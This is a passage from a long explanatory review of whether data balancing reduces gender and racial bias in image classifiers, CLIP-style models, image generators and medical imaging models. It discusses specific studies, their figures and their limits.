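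In a test with CIFAR-10, Bachoc and colleagues cut one of the ten classes to a fraction of its 5,000 images. They counted the epochs until overall training accuracy reached 90%, and how many more the reduced class needed to reach the same accuracy. For ResNet-18, the extra time was 292% when the class kept 1% of its images, 164% at 10%, 113% at 30% and zero at 80%. The delay disappeared before the data were fully balanced, which supports balancing as a remedy for this particular problem.

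Their advice to train longer warrants caution because they mostly measured accuracy on the training images, where a model can get rare images right by memorising them. Idrissi et al. and LaBonte et al. measured accuracy on new images and found that it fell for rare combinations when training with oversampling went on too long.

The theorem does not apply to groups of equal size. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) cover that case, using nearly the same ratio as Bell and Sagun but with average squared error in place of accuracy. They study ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. In some cases, they first apply a random transformation to the inputs to imitate a simple neural network. They assume that each group's features follow a normal distribution and that the numbers of examples, features and weights all grow without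 limit in fixed proportion.

Under these assumptions, joint training can widen the gap between two groups of equal size with no misleading correlation. A small invented example gives the intuition. Suppose one feature predicts the outcome in both groups, with a true slope of 1 in group A and 2 in group B, and the feature's variance is 4 in A and 1 in B. With unlimited data, separate models would fit both groups perfectly. A single line has to compromise, and the group with more variation pulls harder:

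slope = (4 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (4 + 1) = 1.2

The average squared error is then 4 × (1.2 − 1)² = 0.16 for A and 1 × (1.2 − 2)² = 0.64 for B, a gap that counting the people in each group would not reveal.

The full theory adds the effects of limited data. Amplification was especially strong when a model had more weights than examples and about as many features as examples. In models with more weights than examples, amplification also increased with training time, whereas Hall and colleagues saw the opposite over most of training. The two groups measured different things on very different models, so neither result supports a general rule about when to stop training.

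Subramonian and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits that they coloured red or green at random. In training, they gave wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. Networks trained separately on each colour had quite different error rates, while a single network trained on both did about equally well on each, because the cleaner red labels helped it with the green digits. The theory predicts this result, but here joint training narrowed the gap. Support for the theory's more worrying prediction for balanced groups comes from simulated data and, less directly, from Bell and Sagun's experiments.

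### How far this carries over to photographs of people

Photographs of people seem to meet the condition under which Hall and colleagues found amplification. Networks recognise the recorded gender in CelebA almost perfectly, whereas many objects in COCO are small or partly hidden. A network would probably learn gender first and exaggerate any correlation between gender and the label. Joint balance removes the direct reward for doing so, and the digit and hair-colour results suggest that this makes a real difference.

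In photographs, men and women differ in more than one respect. Hall and colleagues inverted images at random, but gender is not randomly assigned to the people in a photograph, and clothes, poses and surroundings vary with it. CelebA avoids some of this by cropping closely to the face, but balancing still left a gap there. The benchmarks also require only a single yes-or-no prediction, while a COCO model predicts dozens of objects whose combinations can reveal gender. Success on Waterbirds does not contradict the 2019 result, because it is measured by worst-group accuracy rather than leakage.

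Hall and colleagues' images could help settle the doubt about that result, which is whether continuous scores leak group membership that the model's decisions don't use. At ε = 0, a network has no correlated feature to learn. If an attacker could still tell from the scores which images were inverted, hidden features would not be needed to explain leakage in balanced data. The digit experiment suggests that the attacker would fail, because colour could no longer be recovered even from the representation that the scores come from. Such a failure would strengthen the case for hidden features in COCO.

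## Can balancing reach features that nobody labelled?

Balancing works well when researchers know which feature is misleading and have labels for it. In photographs of people, few cues to gender are labelled, so some researchers have started changing the photographs instead of resampling them.

### Balanced labels, unbalanced combinations

Even labelled objects can reveal gender after balancing, because researchers usually balance one label at a time. Take an invented set of 200 photographs:

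| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Cup and laptop | 40 | 10 |
| Cup only | 10 | 40 |
| Laptop only | 10 | 40 |
| Neither | 40 | 10 |

Cups and laptops each appear with 50 women and 50 men, so each object is jointly balanced. But guessing "woman" for images with both objects or neither, and "man" for images with exactly one, is right for 160 of the 200 images. Training can still reward a model for using gender, because once the model has detected a laptop, a cup is likely if the person is a woman (40 of 50 images) and unlikely if the person is a man (10 of 50).

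Zhao, Andrews and Xiang found a real case in imSitu. Photographs labelled "unloading" skew towards men, and so do indoor photographs, but photographs of people unloading something indoors skew towards women. Men tend to be shown unloading packages outdoors, and women unloading laundry or dishes indoors.

They then split images of handwritten digits into two groups and planted such a pattern in them. They turned corner pixels white so that each was white equally often in both groups, but 80% of the images with certain pairs of white pixels belonged to one group. In the trained network's predictions, that share rose to 92% for one pair and 99% for another. Measures that consider one pixel at a time gave a score of zero.

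Their results on real photographs are harder to interpret. They oversampled COCO until, for each of 52 objects, women and men each appeared in 47.5% to 52.5% of the images. The gender shares in the predictions differed from those in the training data by an average of 5.5 percentage points for single objects, and 21.9 points when the researchers included combinations of objects.

These averages ignore the direction of each change, so random variation in rare combinations raises them too. With the signs kept, the second figure was −16.3, so the predictions were on average less skewed than the training data. The largest changes, of 100 points, involved combinations such as a dog, a pizza and a couch. By the formula, a 100-point change requires that everyone pictured with the combination in training had one gender and everyone the model predicted it for had the other, which suggests very few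 images. The digit experiment shows that a model can exaggerate an unbalanced combination, but the COCO figures don't show that models generally do. The same caution applies to the finding that subsampling COCO raised the average change from 14.5 to 17.2 points.

Balancing combinations of objects as well is not practical, because they soon outnumber the images. The 51 objects other than "person", which is in every image, form 1,275 pairs and 20,825 groups of three, while the COCO training set had 18,177 images before oversampling. There are 2⁵¹ possible combinations of any size, or about two quadrillion.

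Most of these combinations never occur, and many of those that do are rare. If the only photograph of a dog, a pizza and a couch shows a man, discarding or repeating images cannot produce one with a woman.

### When resampling creates a new correlation

Resampling can also unbalance a feature that was already balanced. Schrouff and colleagues use causal graphs to analyse when this happens. In these graphs, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second.

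Suppose many of a dataset's skiing photographs come from a men's ski team. The graph is

skis in the picture ← skiing ← source of the photograph → gender

Joint balancing works as intended here. It changes how often each combination of label and gender occurs, but not what the photographs in each combination look like. Whether skis are visible depends only on whether the person is skiing, so making skiing equally common among women and men makes visible skis equally common too.

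The result is different when the label is somebody's judgement of the picture. Suppose annotators decide who looks "professional", and both a suit and being a man make them more likely to say yes:

suit → "professional" ← gender

In this invented set of 400 photographs, suits are equally common among men and women. Joint balancing gives a weight of 0.71 to men with the label and women without it, and 1.67 to everyone else.

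| | Images | Labelled "professional" | Weighted images after balancing | Share labelled "professional" after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in suits | 100 | 90 | 81 | 79% |
| Men not in suits | 100 | 50 | 119 | 30% |
| Women in suits | 100 | 50 | 119 | 70% |
| Women not in suits | 100 | 10 | 81 | 21% |

After balancing, the "professional" label applies to half the men and half the women. But suits, which were equally common among men and women before balancing, now appear on 60% of the women and 40% of the men. The annotators rarely called a woman professional unless she wore a suit, so 83% of the women with the label wear one, compared with 64% of the men with the label. Balancing gives those women more weight, which makes suits more common among women in the data. It also doesn't fully remove the benefit of using gender to predict the label, because a man in a suit is still more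 likely to have the label than a woman in a suit.

Schrouff and colleagues simulated a graph of this shape and also found that balancing removed the correlation between the label and the attribute but created one between the attribute and the feature that should determine the label.

This matters most when developers combine balancing with another remedy. A penalty on predictions that depend on gender would let a model use suits in the original data, where suits are unrelated to gender. After balancing, the same penalty would discourage the model from using them. In an experiment on the helpfulness of Amazon reviews that added an artificial attribute to the text, models trained with such a penalty were less accurate on balanced data than on the original data.

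Object labels usually fit the skiing graph, since the object determines what the camera records. But resampling still misses surroundings such as the unlabelled children in the cooking example. Setting the gender of the person in each picture, instead of selecting pictures by gender, is one way to separate gender from surroundings that nobody labelled.

### Painting a new person into the photograph

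Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, did this with an image generator. They processed each COCO training image in three steps:

1. They masked the largest person in the image, and also the second largest if that person took up more than 55,000 pixels.
2. An inpainting model, which fills a masked region to match a text description, painted in a woman 30 times and a man 30 times. The description was the image's caption, with the gendered word changed where necessary.
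3. Three filters ranked the 30 versions for each gender, and the researchers kept the version with the best combined rank.

The first filter used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to score how well the new picture fitted the description. The second compared the objects a detector found in the new picture with those it found in the original. The third shrank both pictures to 14 by 14 pixels and compared their colours.

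The new training set contains each scene once with a synthetic woman and once with a synthetic man. Every feature outside the mask, and every combination of those features, is therefore equally common with both genders, whether or not anyone labelled it. In the cooking example, all 120 scenes with a child would exist in both versions, so children would appear in 30% of the images of each gender instead of mostly in images of women. The painted man and woman also fill the same outline, which equalises their size, position and much of their pose.

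Hirota and colleagues replaced the person in both versions partly to avoid changing how real people look without their consent. This also prevents networks from using traces of painting as a shortcut for predicting gender. When they instead kept the real photographs and added only the missing gender, most of the painted people were women, because most of the real photographs show men. To test whether networks relied on these traces, they painted over a random body part, such as a hand, in the test photographs. One network trained on the mixture predicted 3.2 men for every woman in the untouched photographs, but only 0.6 after the painting. It had apparently learned to treat traces of painting as a sign of a woman. For the same type of network trained only on painted images, the ratio hardly changed, from 2.1 to 2.0.

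### Results on COCO

Hirota and colleagues tested every model on real photographs. Their leakage score is model leakage minus the leakage of the true labels, with each correct guess weighted by the attacker's confidence. They also masked the people in the test images and calculated how lopsided the models' gender predictions became. A ratio of 1 means that a model predicted "man" and "woman" equally often. These are the results for a ResNet-50:

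| | Mean average precision | Masked-person ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Oversampling | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Subsampling | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Reweighting | 64.9 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Real and painted images | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Painted images only | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| Adversarial training | 63.3 | – | 3.3 |

Resampling helped somewhat here, and the apparent conflict with the 2019 experiments probably comes from a difference in scoring. Hirota and colleagues appear to subtract the same figure, the leakage of the original labels, for every method, so a lower score means that the predictions leak less information about gender in total. That total also fell in 2019, and only the excess over the leakage of the balanced labels stayed the same.

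Subsampling reduced leakage much less than oversampling did. Hirota and colleagues think that losing variety in the data makes a model rely more on the cues that remain. The small balanced COCO dataset of 2019 raised the same concern. The comparison is not exact because the two methods came from different papers and used different criteria for balance.

Painting reduced leakage with almost no loss of accuracy, so extra mistakes can't explain the improvement. Its advantage over ordinary balancing is less certain. On COCO, reweighting did almost as well as painting with this network, but painting left clearly less leakage with a stronger one, ConvNeXt (8.2 against 12.9). On OpenImages with ResNet-50, reweighting left less leakage than painting (13.1 against 14.6, both down from 18.9).

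No method brought leakage to zero. Adversarial training came closest on both datasets and with all three networks tested, though it reduced accuracy by several points.

The masked-person ratio of 1.1 fits the theory, because surroundings don't predict gender in the painted training set. The high ratios are weaker evidence of stereotyping, because a model trained mostly on images of men will do best by guessing "man" when it can't see the person, even if it ignores the objects.

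Painting needs no group labels, because the group is given in the description. Hirota and colleagues used it to balance skin tone in COCO, whose training images have no skin-tone labels. Skin-tone leakage fell from 3.2 to 2.3 with the ResNet-50 and from 7.1 to 3.7 with another network.

### Why some leakage remains

Some leakage would probably remain even if every painted image were perfect. Painting breaks the link between children and gender but leaves the one between children and cooking. In the cooking example, 160 of the 240 painted images with a child would show cooking, so a model would still benefit from treating a child as a sign of cooking. In the original photographs, children still appear more often with women, so such a model would still predict "cooking" far more often for women than for men.

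Painting removes the reward for predicting objects from the person's gender. For example, a network trained on the original photographs wrongly detected a tie in a picture with a surfboard, apparently because ties often appear with men. The network trained on painted images did not make this mistake.

The painted people are another likely source of leakage. Image generators tend to give women brighter clothing, for instance. The filters compare each picture only with its original, so a consistent difference between painted women and painted men could survive. Crowd workers judged the clothing and nearby objects similar to the originals in 57% of cases with all three filters and 9% with none. For colours, the figures were 46% and 7%. In the 2019 experiments, covering the person removed about half the excess leakage on COCO, so differences in clothes and hair could matter a great deal.

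Clothing may also explain the weaker results on OpenImages, which has labels for ties, suits and dresses. The painted images keep the labels of the originals, so an image may still be labelled "dress" when the painted person isn't wearing one.

Evidence of bias in other image-editing models is mixed. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) found that the editors it tested lightened skin in 62% to 71% of edited portraits. The rate was 72% to 75% for portraits of Indian and Black people and 44% for those of White people. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found that most models made requested changes with little or no gender or skin-tone bias, but that the models made more unrequested changes to pictures of men, especially dark-skinned men.

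*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) shows that editing one attribute of an image often alters clothing, background or lighting as well. Partly for this reason, *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) considers earlier editing methods unreliable even for testing fairness. It used a newer editor and filtered the output to get 720 pairs of test images from CelebA and 632 from another face dataset. Inpainting avoids part of the problem because it leaves everything outside the mask unchanged.

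### Finding the misleading feature and editing it

A newer method targets the link that painting a new person leaves in place, between the misleading feature and the label. Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, first have a vision-language model list keywords for every training image. For each class, they keep the keywords that make the class more likely, then choose the one with the highest mutual information:

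MI(Z; W) = H(Z) − H(Z | W)

Z is whether an image belongs to the class, W is whether it has the keyword, and H is uncertainty in bits. Mutual information is how much knowing W reduces uncertainty about Z. The method needs both steps. Without mutual information, it returned rare keywords such as "snacks" for young faces and "brazil" for old ones, and without the first step it returned "man" for both.

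An image editor then changes the chosen feature or the class. For example, if most of the young people in a dataset are women and most of the old people are men, the editor changes photographs of young women to show young men or old women. The researchers add the edited images to the real photographs.

In the jointly balanced cooking example, the mutual information with cooking is zero for gender and 0.035 bits for the presence of a child. The method would therefore ignore gender and could pick out children without anyone having labelled them. But a stove would score far higher, even though it is a legitimate cue for cooking. Mutual information doesn't distinguish misleading features from legitimate ones, and Seo and colleagues exclude only the keyword for the class itself.

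In the first four rows of this table, every training image followed the misleading pattern. Resampling could not have balanced these datasets, because they contained no exceptions to repeat.

| Accuracy (%) | Exceptions: ordinary training | Exceptions: BiasEdit | Other images: ordinary training | Other images: BiasEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.6 | 91.3 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Young and old faces (gender) | 38.0 | 62.5 | 99.3 | 98.9 |
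| Dogs and cats (fur colour) | 20.0 | 59.0 | 97.3 | 96.9 |
| Waterbirds | 21.7 | 58.3 | 95.1 | 91.5 |
| Doctors and nurses from the web (gender) | 44.0 | 53.1 | 92.4 | 88.3 |

Accuracy on exceptions improved greatly on the first four datasets, and most of the gain did not come from having more images. Training on a random sample of the new dataset, no larger than the original, gave nearly the same average accuracy on three of the four. Editing images also worked much better than generating new ones from captions. On faces, average accuracy was 80.7% with edited images, 68.6% with no added images, and 62.0% with generated ones. Captions omit details such as pose and camera angle, so the generated images differed from the originals in many ways.

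The method can handle more than one feature at a time. In a version of CelebA where smiling was correlated with being both female and young, it raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 46.9% to 63.4%.

The gain on web photographs of doctors and nurses was much smaller, and accuracy on the other images fell by four points. Mixing real and edited images may also limit the method. When every real photograph follows the pattern, every exception is an edited image, so a network could learn to apply a different rule wherever it detects traces of editing, which would not help with real exceptions. Seo and colleagues did not run the kind of test that exposed this shortcut in the painted COCO images. Their main editor, Step1X-Edit, also followed instructions worse than the other editors tested in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*.

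The method finds only features that the vision-language model describes, and it edits only the one or two strongest for each class. Many of the gender cues that Meister and colleagues found in COCO, such as average colour and body position, are individually weak and unlikely to appear in a list of keywords.

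## Does balancing work for models trained on web-scale images and text?

Balancing or editing COCO means working through roughly 20,000 photographs and a fixed list of objects. CLIP, the image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images, and some of its successors learned from billions. Nobody can inspect data on that scale by hand, and the models have no fixed list of labels to balance.

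### How CLIP-style models learn

A CLIP-style model has two networks, one for images and one for text. Both networks output vectors of the same length, usually called embeddings. Training uses batches of images with the captions that accompanied them on the web. It makes each image's embedding more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of the other captions in the batch.

After training, the model can score any set of captions for an image:

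p(caption k) = exp(z · tₖ / T) / Σ exp(z · tⱼ / T)

Here z is the image's embedding, tₖ is the embedding of caption k, the sum runs over all the captions, and T is a number learned in training. Suppose a photograph's similarity is 0.30 to "a photo of a nurse" and 0.25 to "a photo of a doctor". With T at 0.05 and only these two captions, the model gives "nurse" a probability of 73%. A small difference in similarity can produce a large difference in probability, so even a weak association between nurses and women can determine which caption the model picks.

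A user can classify images this way without training the model any further, simply by writing down the labels. This is zero-shot classification.

### Why complete balancing is impossible

Joint balance requires a list of labels, but a CLIP-style model accepts any phrase as a label. A developer can balance "pilot" and "nurse" and still miss "trustworthy", or a word nobody thought of. Making the model blind to gender is not a good alternative because, as Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CLIP the Bias*, the model might then be unable to tell "mother" from "father" in a caption.

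Balancing also requires group labels, which web images lack. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic classifiers to label almost 200 million people in a widely used training set. The classifiers labelled about 42% as men, 35% as women, and the rest as mixed or unclear.

They then took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they calculated women's share of the images whose captions contain it, and compared this with how strongly models trained on such data associate the word with women. A linear fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation between words in one CLIP model's associations, depending on the test images, and about 64% in those of two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

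This suggests that direct associations in the data matter a great deal, but not that balancing them would remove 60% or 70% of the bias. The figure measures how well the data predict which words lean further towards one gender than others. If a model doubled every association in its data, the line would fit perfectly, even though half of the model's bias would be amplification. Measuring how much bias balancing removes requires training models on balanced data.

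### The balancing algorithm in *CLIP the Bias*

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested data balancing with more than 150 models. They distinguish two kinds of bias, which an invented set of 1,000 images can illustrate. The set has 600 images of men and 400 of women, and 120 of the men and 20 of the women are pilots.

- **Representation bias** is the largest difference between a group's share of the data and a target share. If the target is 50%, it is 10 percentage points here.
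- **Association bias** is the largest difference between how often a label occurs with a group and how often it occurs without it. Pilots make up 20% of the men and 5% of the women, so it is 15 points.

Removing representation bias produces group balance. Also removing association bias produces joint balance, but only for the listed labels. The same definitions apply to a model if its output probabilities replace the labels.

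The algorithm looks for a weight q for each image that satisfies two conditions:

|E[q(s − π)]| ≤ ε_R

|E[q(s − π)y]| ≤ ε_D

E is the average over the dataset, s is 1 if the image shows the group and 0 if not, π is the target share, y is 1 if the label applies and 0 if not, and ε_R and ε_D are small tolerances. The ε_R condition brings the group's weighted share of the whole dataset close to the target, and the ε_D condition does the same among images with the label. For the pilots, a weight of 1/6 for each man and 1 for each woman would leave the equivalent of 20 men and 20 women.

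Computing exactly which images to keep is too hard for a large dataset, so the algorithm gives each image a weight between 0 and 1. Images with higher weights are more likely to stay in the training set. When the conditions conflict, the algorithm can violate some of them with a penalty. The algorithm kept 90% of the images, whereas balancing COCO in 2019 kept only 27%. One likely reason is that many web images show no people, or nobody in a listed occupation.

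The researchers took gender and occupation labels from an image classifier and a keyword search of the captions. They balanced every combination of the two sources because merging the sources can hide a bias. In their eight-image example, half of each group is labeled with an occupation when the sources are merged. With the image labels alone, half of one group and none of the other has that label, and the image network would learn this imbalance.

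One dataset balanced gender and occupations, and another also balanced gender against 42 proxies, which are words such as "briefcase" and "computer" that may link gender to an occupation indirectly. Even with gender and occupations balanced, a model might associate pilots with men because cockpits resemble machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

### What balancing changed

The researchers trained each model on one billion image-text pairs. They varied the network and embedding sizes, and trained some models on the original data and then the balanced data, or in the reverse order.

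The study measured representation bias by asking the models to choose between "man" and "woman" for 8,000 ImageNet pictures, few of which show people. Models trained on the original data favoured "man", and more training did not help. Balancing reduced this tendency, and adding the proxies reduced it further, especially in models that had large embeddings and were trained for a long time.

The researchers measured association bias by comparing the probabilities that the models gave each occupation for pictures of men and of women. Longer training on the original data increased the bias, and balancing reduced it. For this bias, however, adding the proxies made balancing less effective. The researchers think the extra conditions competed with the ones for occupations, since the algorithm could not satisfy them all.

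The timing of the balanced data also affected the two biases differently. Representation bias depended mostly on the data the model saw last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Association bias depended on how much of the training used balanced data, whether that data came early or late. One possible reason is that a small adjustment can correct a single general tendency towards "man", while associations with dozens of occupations have to change one by one.

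Balancing improved image classification on average but made the models worse at matching photographs with captions. This seems to be because the algorithm removed many images of people. An automatic detector found about 25% fewer adults in the balanced data. ImageNet contains few people, but about 40% of COCO images have captions that mention them. When the researchers removed images of people at random, classification also improved and caption matching also got worse. Adding new pictures of people might therefore prevent the decline in caption matching.

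The researchers also trained two models for longer, on ten billion examples each, after filtering out images that did not fit their captions. These used SigLIP, a variant of CLIP that learns to decide separately for each image and caption whether they belong together. To test for association bias, they showed the models a random man and a random woman and asked which one had a given occupation. The table gives the difference between how often a model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation with the largest difference:

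| | Original data | Balanced, with proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference, FairFace (points) | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Largest difference, UTKFace (points) | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Largest difference, MIAP (points) | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet zero-shot accuracy (%) | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| Correct COCO caption among top five (%) | 86.0 | 87.1 |

Balancing reduced the largest difference by 12% to 28%, but substantial bias remained. On FairFace, the balanced model still chose the same gender about 65% of the time for the occupation with the most bias, although a face gives no good evidence of someone's job. Balancing did not reduce quality this time. The paper gives no margins of error for these models, so the small gains in accuracy may be due to chance.

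Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing is "impactful but insufficient" for fair behaviour. They recommend balancing the data from the start of training and using other methods as well. A side experiment on census data supports this advice. Balancing reduced the difference between men and women in predictions of high income from 18.6 to 9.1 points, while methods that changed the training objective or the decision thresholds reduced it to about one point but led to somewhat more errors.

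Google DeepMind has since used the same filters for a released family of models. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report in *SigLIP 2* that representation bias fell from 35.5% in the older model to 7.3% in a new one of the same size and image resolution. The older model matched random images with "men" rather than "women" more than 85% of the time. But the new models also differ in their training objectives and languages, so the filters may not explain the whole drop. The paper gives no figure for association bias, which was the harder problem in the earlier experiments. It also reports little or no improvement in how evenly the models recognise objects from households with different incomes or from different regions.

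### Whether balanced fine-tuning can override pretraining

Most developers cannot afford to train a model on billions of images, so they fine-tune a finished one, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for their own task. The CLIP experiments suggest that a short period of balanced training at the end does little to change a model's associations. Wang and Russakovsky are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*.

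In one experiment, they fine-tuned a network on 1,024 celebrity faces to detect bags under the eyes. Half the faces were women's, but women made up only 20% of the people with bags. The network wrongly detected bags much more often in men. They then raised women's share of the people with bags in the training data, either by adding different images or by reweighting the existing ones, and left the test data unchanged:

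| Women among people with bags | Different images: AUC | Different images: gap in false positives (points) | Reweighting: AUC | Reweighting: gap in false positives (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 | 0.89 | 45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 | 0.89 | 34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 | 0.86 | 17 |

A modest change removed much of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. Reweighting helped less than adding new images, presumably because it reuses the same few images of women. Results on COCO were less consistent, but raising women's share of the images with chairs from 20% to 40% cut the gap from 2.4 points to 0.2 with no loss of accuracy.

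Fine-tuning data can also make up for kinds of images that were missing from pretraining. The researchers took a network pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on 128 images to recognise household objects, and tested it on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world. Raising Dollar Street's share of the 128 images from 10% to 20% increased accuracy from 8.4% to 21.7%. A network pretrained on more geographically diverse images reached only 13.1% when Dollar Street's share was 10%. All these accuracies are very low, so the comparison is only suggestive.

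The two sets of findings are compatible. Wang and Russakovsky corrected one known association in the task they were training the network to do, while Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested many occupations in a general-purpose model. Wang and Russakovsky also used only one type of network and retrained all its layers. They think an earlier study found more persistent bias because it froze some layers. Their approach requires fine-tuning, so it doesn't help people who use CLIP for zero-shot classification.

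*Freeze and Reveal* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP itself using counterfactual data augmentation, which adds versions of training examples with the gender changed, and then tested whether CLIP could match pictures of people at work with the right pronoun. When the picture showed one person, correcting only the image network eliminated the gap in accuracy between men and women, and accuracy was 96%. When it showed two people, the gap fell from 0.30 to 0.08, but accuracy was only 58%, not far above guessing, so the smaller gap is weak evidence that bias fell.

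### Editing the embeddings of a finished model

Projection is the most common way to edit a trained model's embeddings without retraining the model. It finds the directions in the embedding space that distinguish men from women, and removes the part of an embedding that lies along them. If v is the embedding of a search query such as "a photo of a doctor", and Pv is the part of v along those directions, projection replaces v with v − Pv.

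Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *WRING Out the Bias*, show that this can increase other biases. They define a query's racial bias, for example, as its cosine similarity to one racial group minus its similarity to another. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two embeddings, so it divides by their lengths, and projection makes the query's embedding shorter. If the directions for race are at right angles to those for gender,

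racial bias after projection = racial bias before × ‖v‖ / ‖v − Pv‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Suppose v has length 1 and its gender part has length 0.6. The rest then has length √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, and a racial bias of 0.20 becomes 0.20 / 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying every image's score by the same number does not change the order of search results. But with gender gone, race accounts for more of the remaining differences between images, and this can change the order.

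WRING, their alternative, replaces the gender part instead of just deleting it:

new embedding = v − Pv + ‖Pv‖w

Here w has length 1, lies within the gender directions, and is equally similar to "man" and "woman". WRING rotates the embedding, which keeps its length of 1 but no longer leans towards either gender. The racial bias stays at 0.20. If race and gender are not at right angles, WRING can change the racial bias too, but usually by less than projection does. In three of the four datasets the researchers tested, the directions for different characteristics were very nearly at right angles.

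WRING requires no retraining, but it needs example images from each group because directions calculated from images worked better than those calculated from text. The researchers tested it on three CLIP models by comparing each group's share of the top search results with its share of the dataset. WRING reduced the targeted bias and changed other biases much less than projection did. Because their measure of change counts decreases as well as increases, this result shows that WRING is more predictable, but not that projection usually makes other biases worse.

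They also tested hair-colour classification on CelebA after correcting only for gender. The table shows the gap in accuracy between groups, in percentage points:

| | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 17.02 | 1.57 | 5.30 | 5.04 |
| Projection | 11.87 | 5.05 | 6.36 | 7.33 |
| WRING | 9.24 | 4.07 | 8.88 | 5.22 |
| FairerCLIP | 11.71 | 13.49 | 12.75 | 13.47 |

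WRING reduced the gender gap most, and raised accuracy for the gender group with the lowest accuracy from 72.78% to 80.56%. FairerCLIP, which needs labels and training, raised that figure to 84.78% but widened all the other gaps considerably. According to MIT EECS's *Solving the "Whac-a-mole dilemma"*, WRING reduced the targeted bias without increasing bias in other areas. The table does not fully support this, because the skin-tone gap grew by more than three points with WRING and by only one with projection.

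WRING works only on CLIP-style models so far. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) presents an editing method for both CLIP and larger models that generate text about images. The method made CLIP's search results less skewed without using group labels for training, but stronger edits gradually reduced the larger models' general performance. The version of CLIP determined whether editing the image network or the text network helped more. The finding in *Freeze and Reveal* that most of the bias lies in the image network may therefore not hold for every version.

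### Current image generators and multimodal models

Recent image generators still produce strong stereotypes. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), six open-weight generators depicted nurses only as women and surgeons mostly as men. For *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. Compared with US workforce statistics, the models underrepresented women by 20 to 46 percentage points on average. Women are 48% of scientists in those statistics, but 82% to 99% of the generated scientists were men. Bias increased from version 1.5 to SDXL, then partly declined in version 3. These studies did not compare balanced with unbalanced training data, so they do not show whether balancing would solve the problem.

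Larger models are not reliably less biased. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 CLIP-style models on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead a model about the type of car. Model size had almost no correlation (0.05) with accuracy on the combination of car, background and object that a model classified worst, while the amount of training data had a moderate one (0.41). Models trained on one filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on that combination, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The models also differed in design, so filtering may not explain the whole difference. The filters selected images for quality and did not balance groups, which suggests that developers can reduce models' reliance on some misleading cues without group labels.

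Developers can also balance the examples in a prompt. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) gave six multimodal models up to eight captioned images before asking them to describe a new one. With Phi-3.5-vision, the rate of gender errors was 1.88 points higher for women than for men when the eight examples showed only men, and 2.14 points higher for men when they showed only women. With four of each, the rate was still 0.75 points higher for women, compared with 0.09 points when the prompt contained no examples.

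The effects were much larger when the models had to choose between "his" and "her" for a person at work. Without examples, one model's error rate was 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men, but after eight examples showing only women, it was 27.2 points higher for men. The gender of the people in the examples made almost no difference on questions that did not call for gendered words.

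Many systems choose prompt examples automatically by their similarity to the new image. When Xiang and colleagues did this with a collection of twice as many men as women, Phi-3.5-vision's errors were about as skewed as when the examples showed only men. Balancing the collection helped only partly, because the most similar images can still be mostly of one gender.

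## Is encoding a protected attribute the harm? Evidence from medical images

Age and sex affect how common many diseases are and sometimes what they look like, so an accurate diagnostic model may need features that also reveal a patient's age or sex. By contrast, a model that detects forks in photographs doesn't need the gender of the person holding the fork. Medical scans are therefore a good place to ask whether encoding a protected attribute is harmful in itself or only when the model misuses it.

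### Recovering race from scans

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can recognise patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists had widely believed to be almost impossible. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the AUROC for identifying Black patients was between 0.94 and 0.99. It stayed at 0.96 or above when the X-rays came from a collection the network had not trained on. The AUROC was 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared a large pretrained model with three radiologists on 480 chest X-rays and reported that the model encodes sex, age and race beyond human levels.

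Gichoya and colleagues tried to find out what the networks were recognising. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, disease labels at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body size 0.65. Networks still did well on images so heavily filtered that the researchers could not tell they were X-rays. In most cases, one ninth of the picture was enough, so masking the revealing part of a scan is not an option. When the researchers trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUROC was lower but still 0.75.

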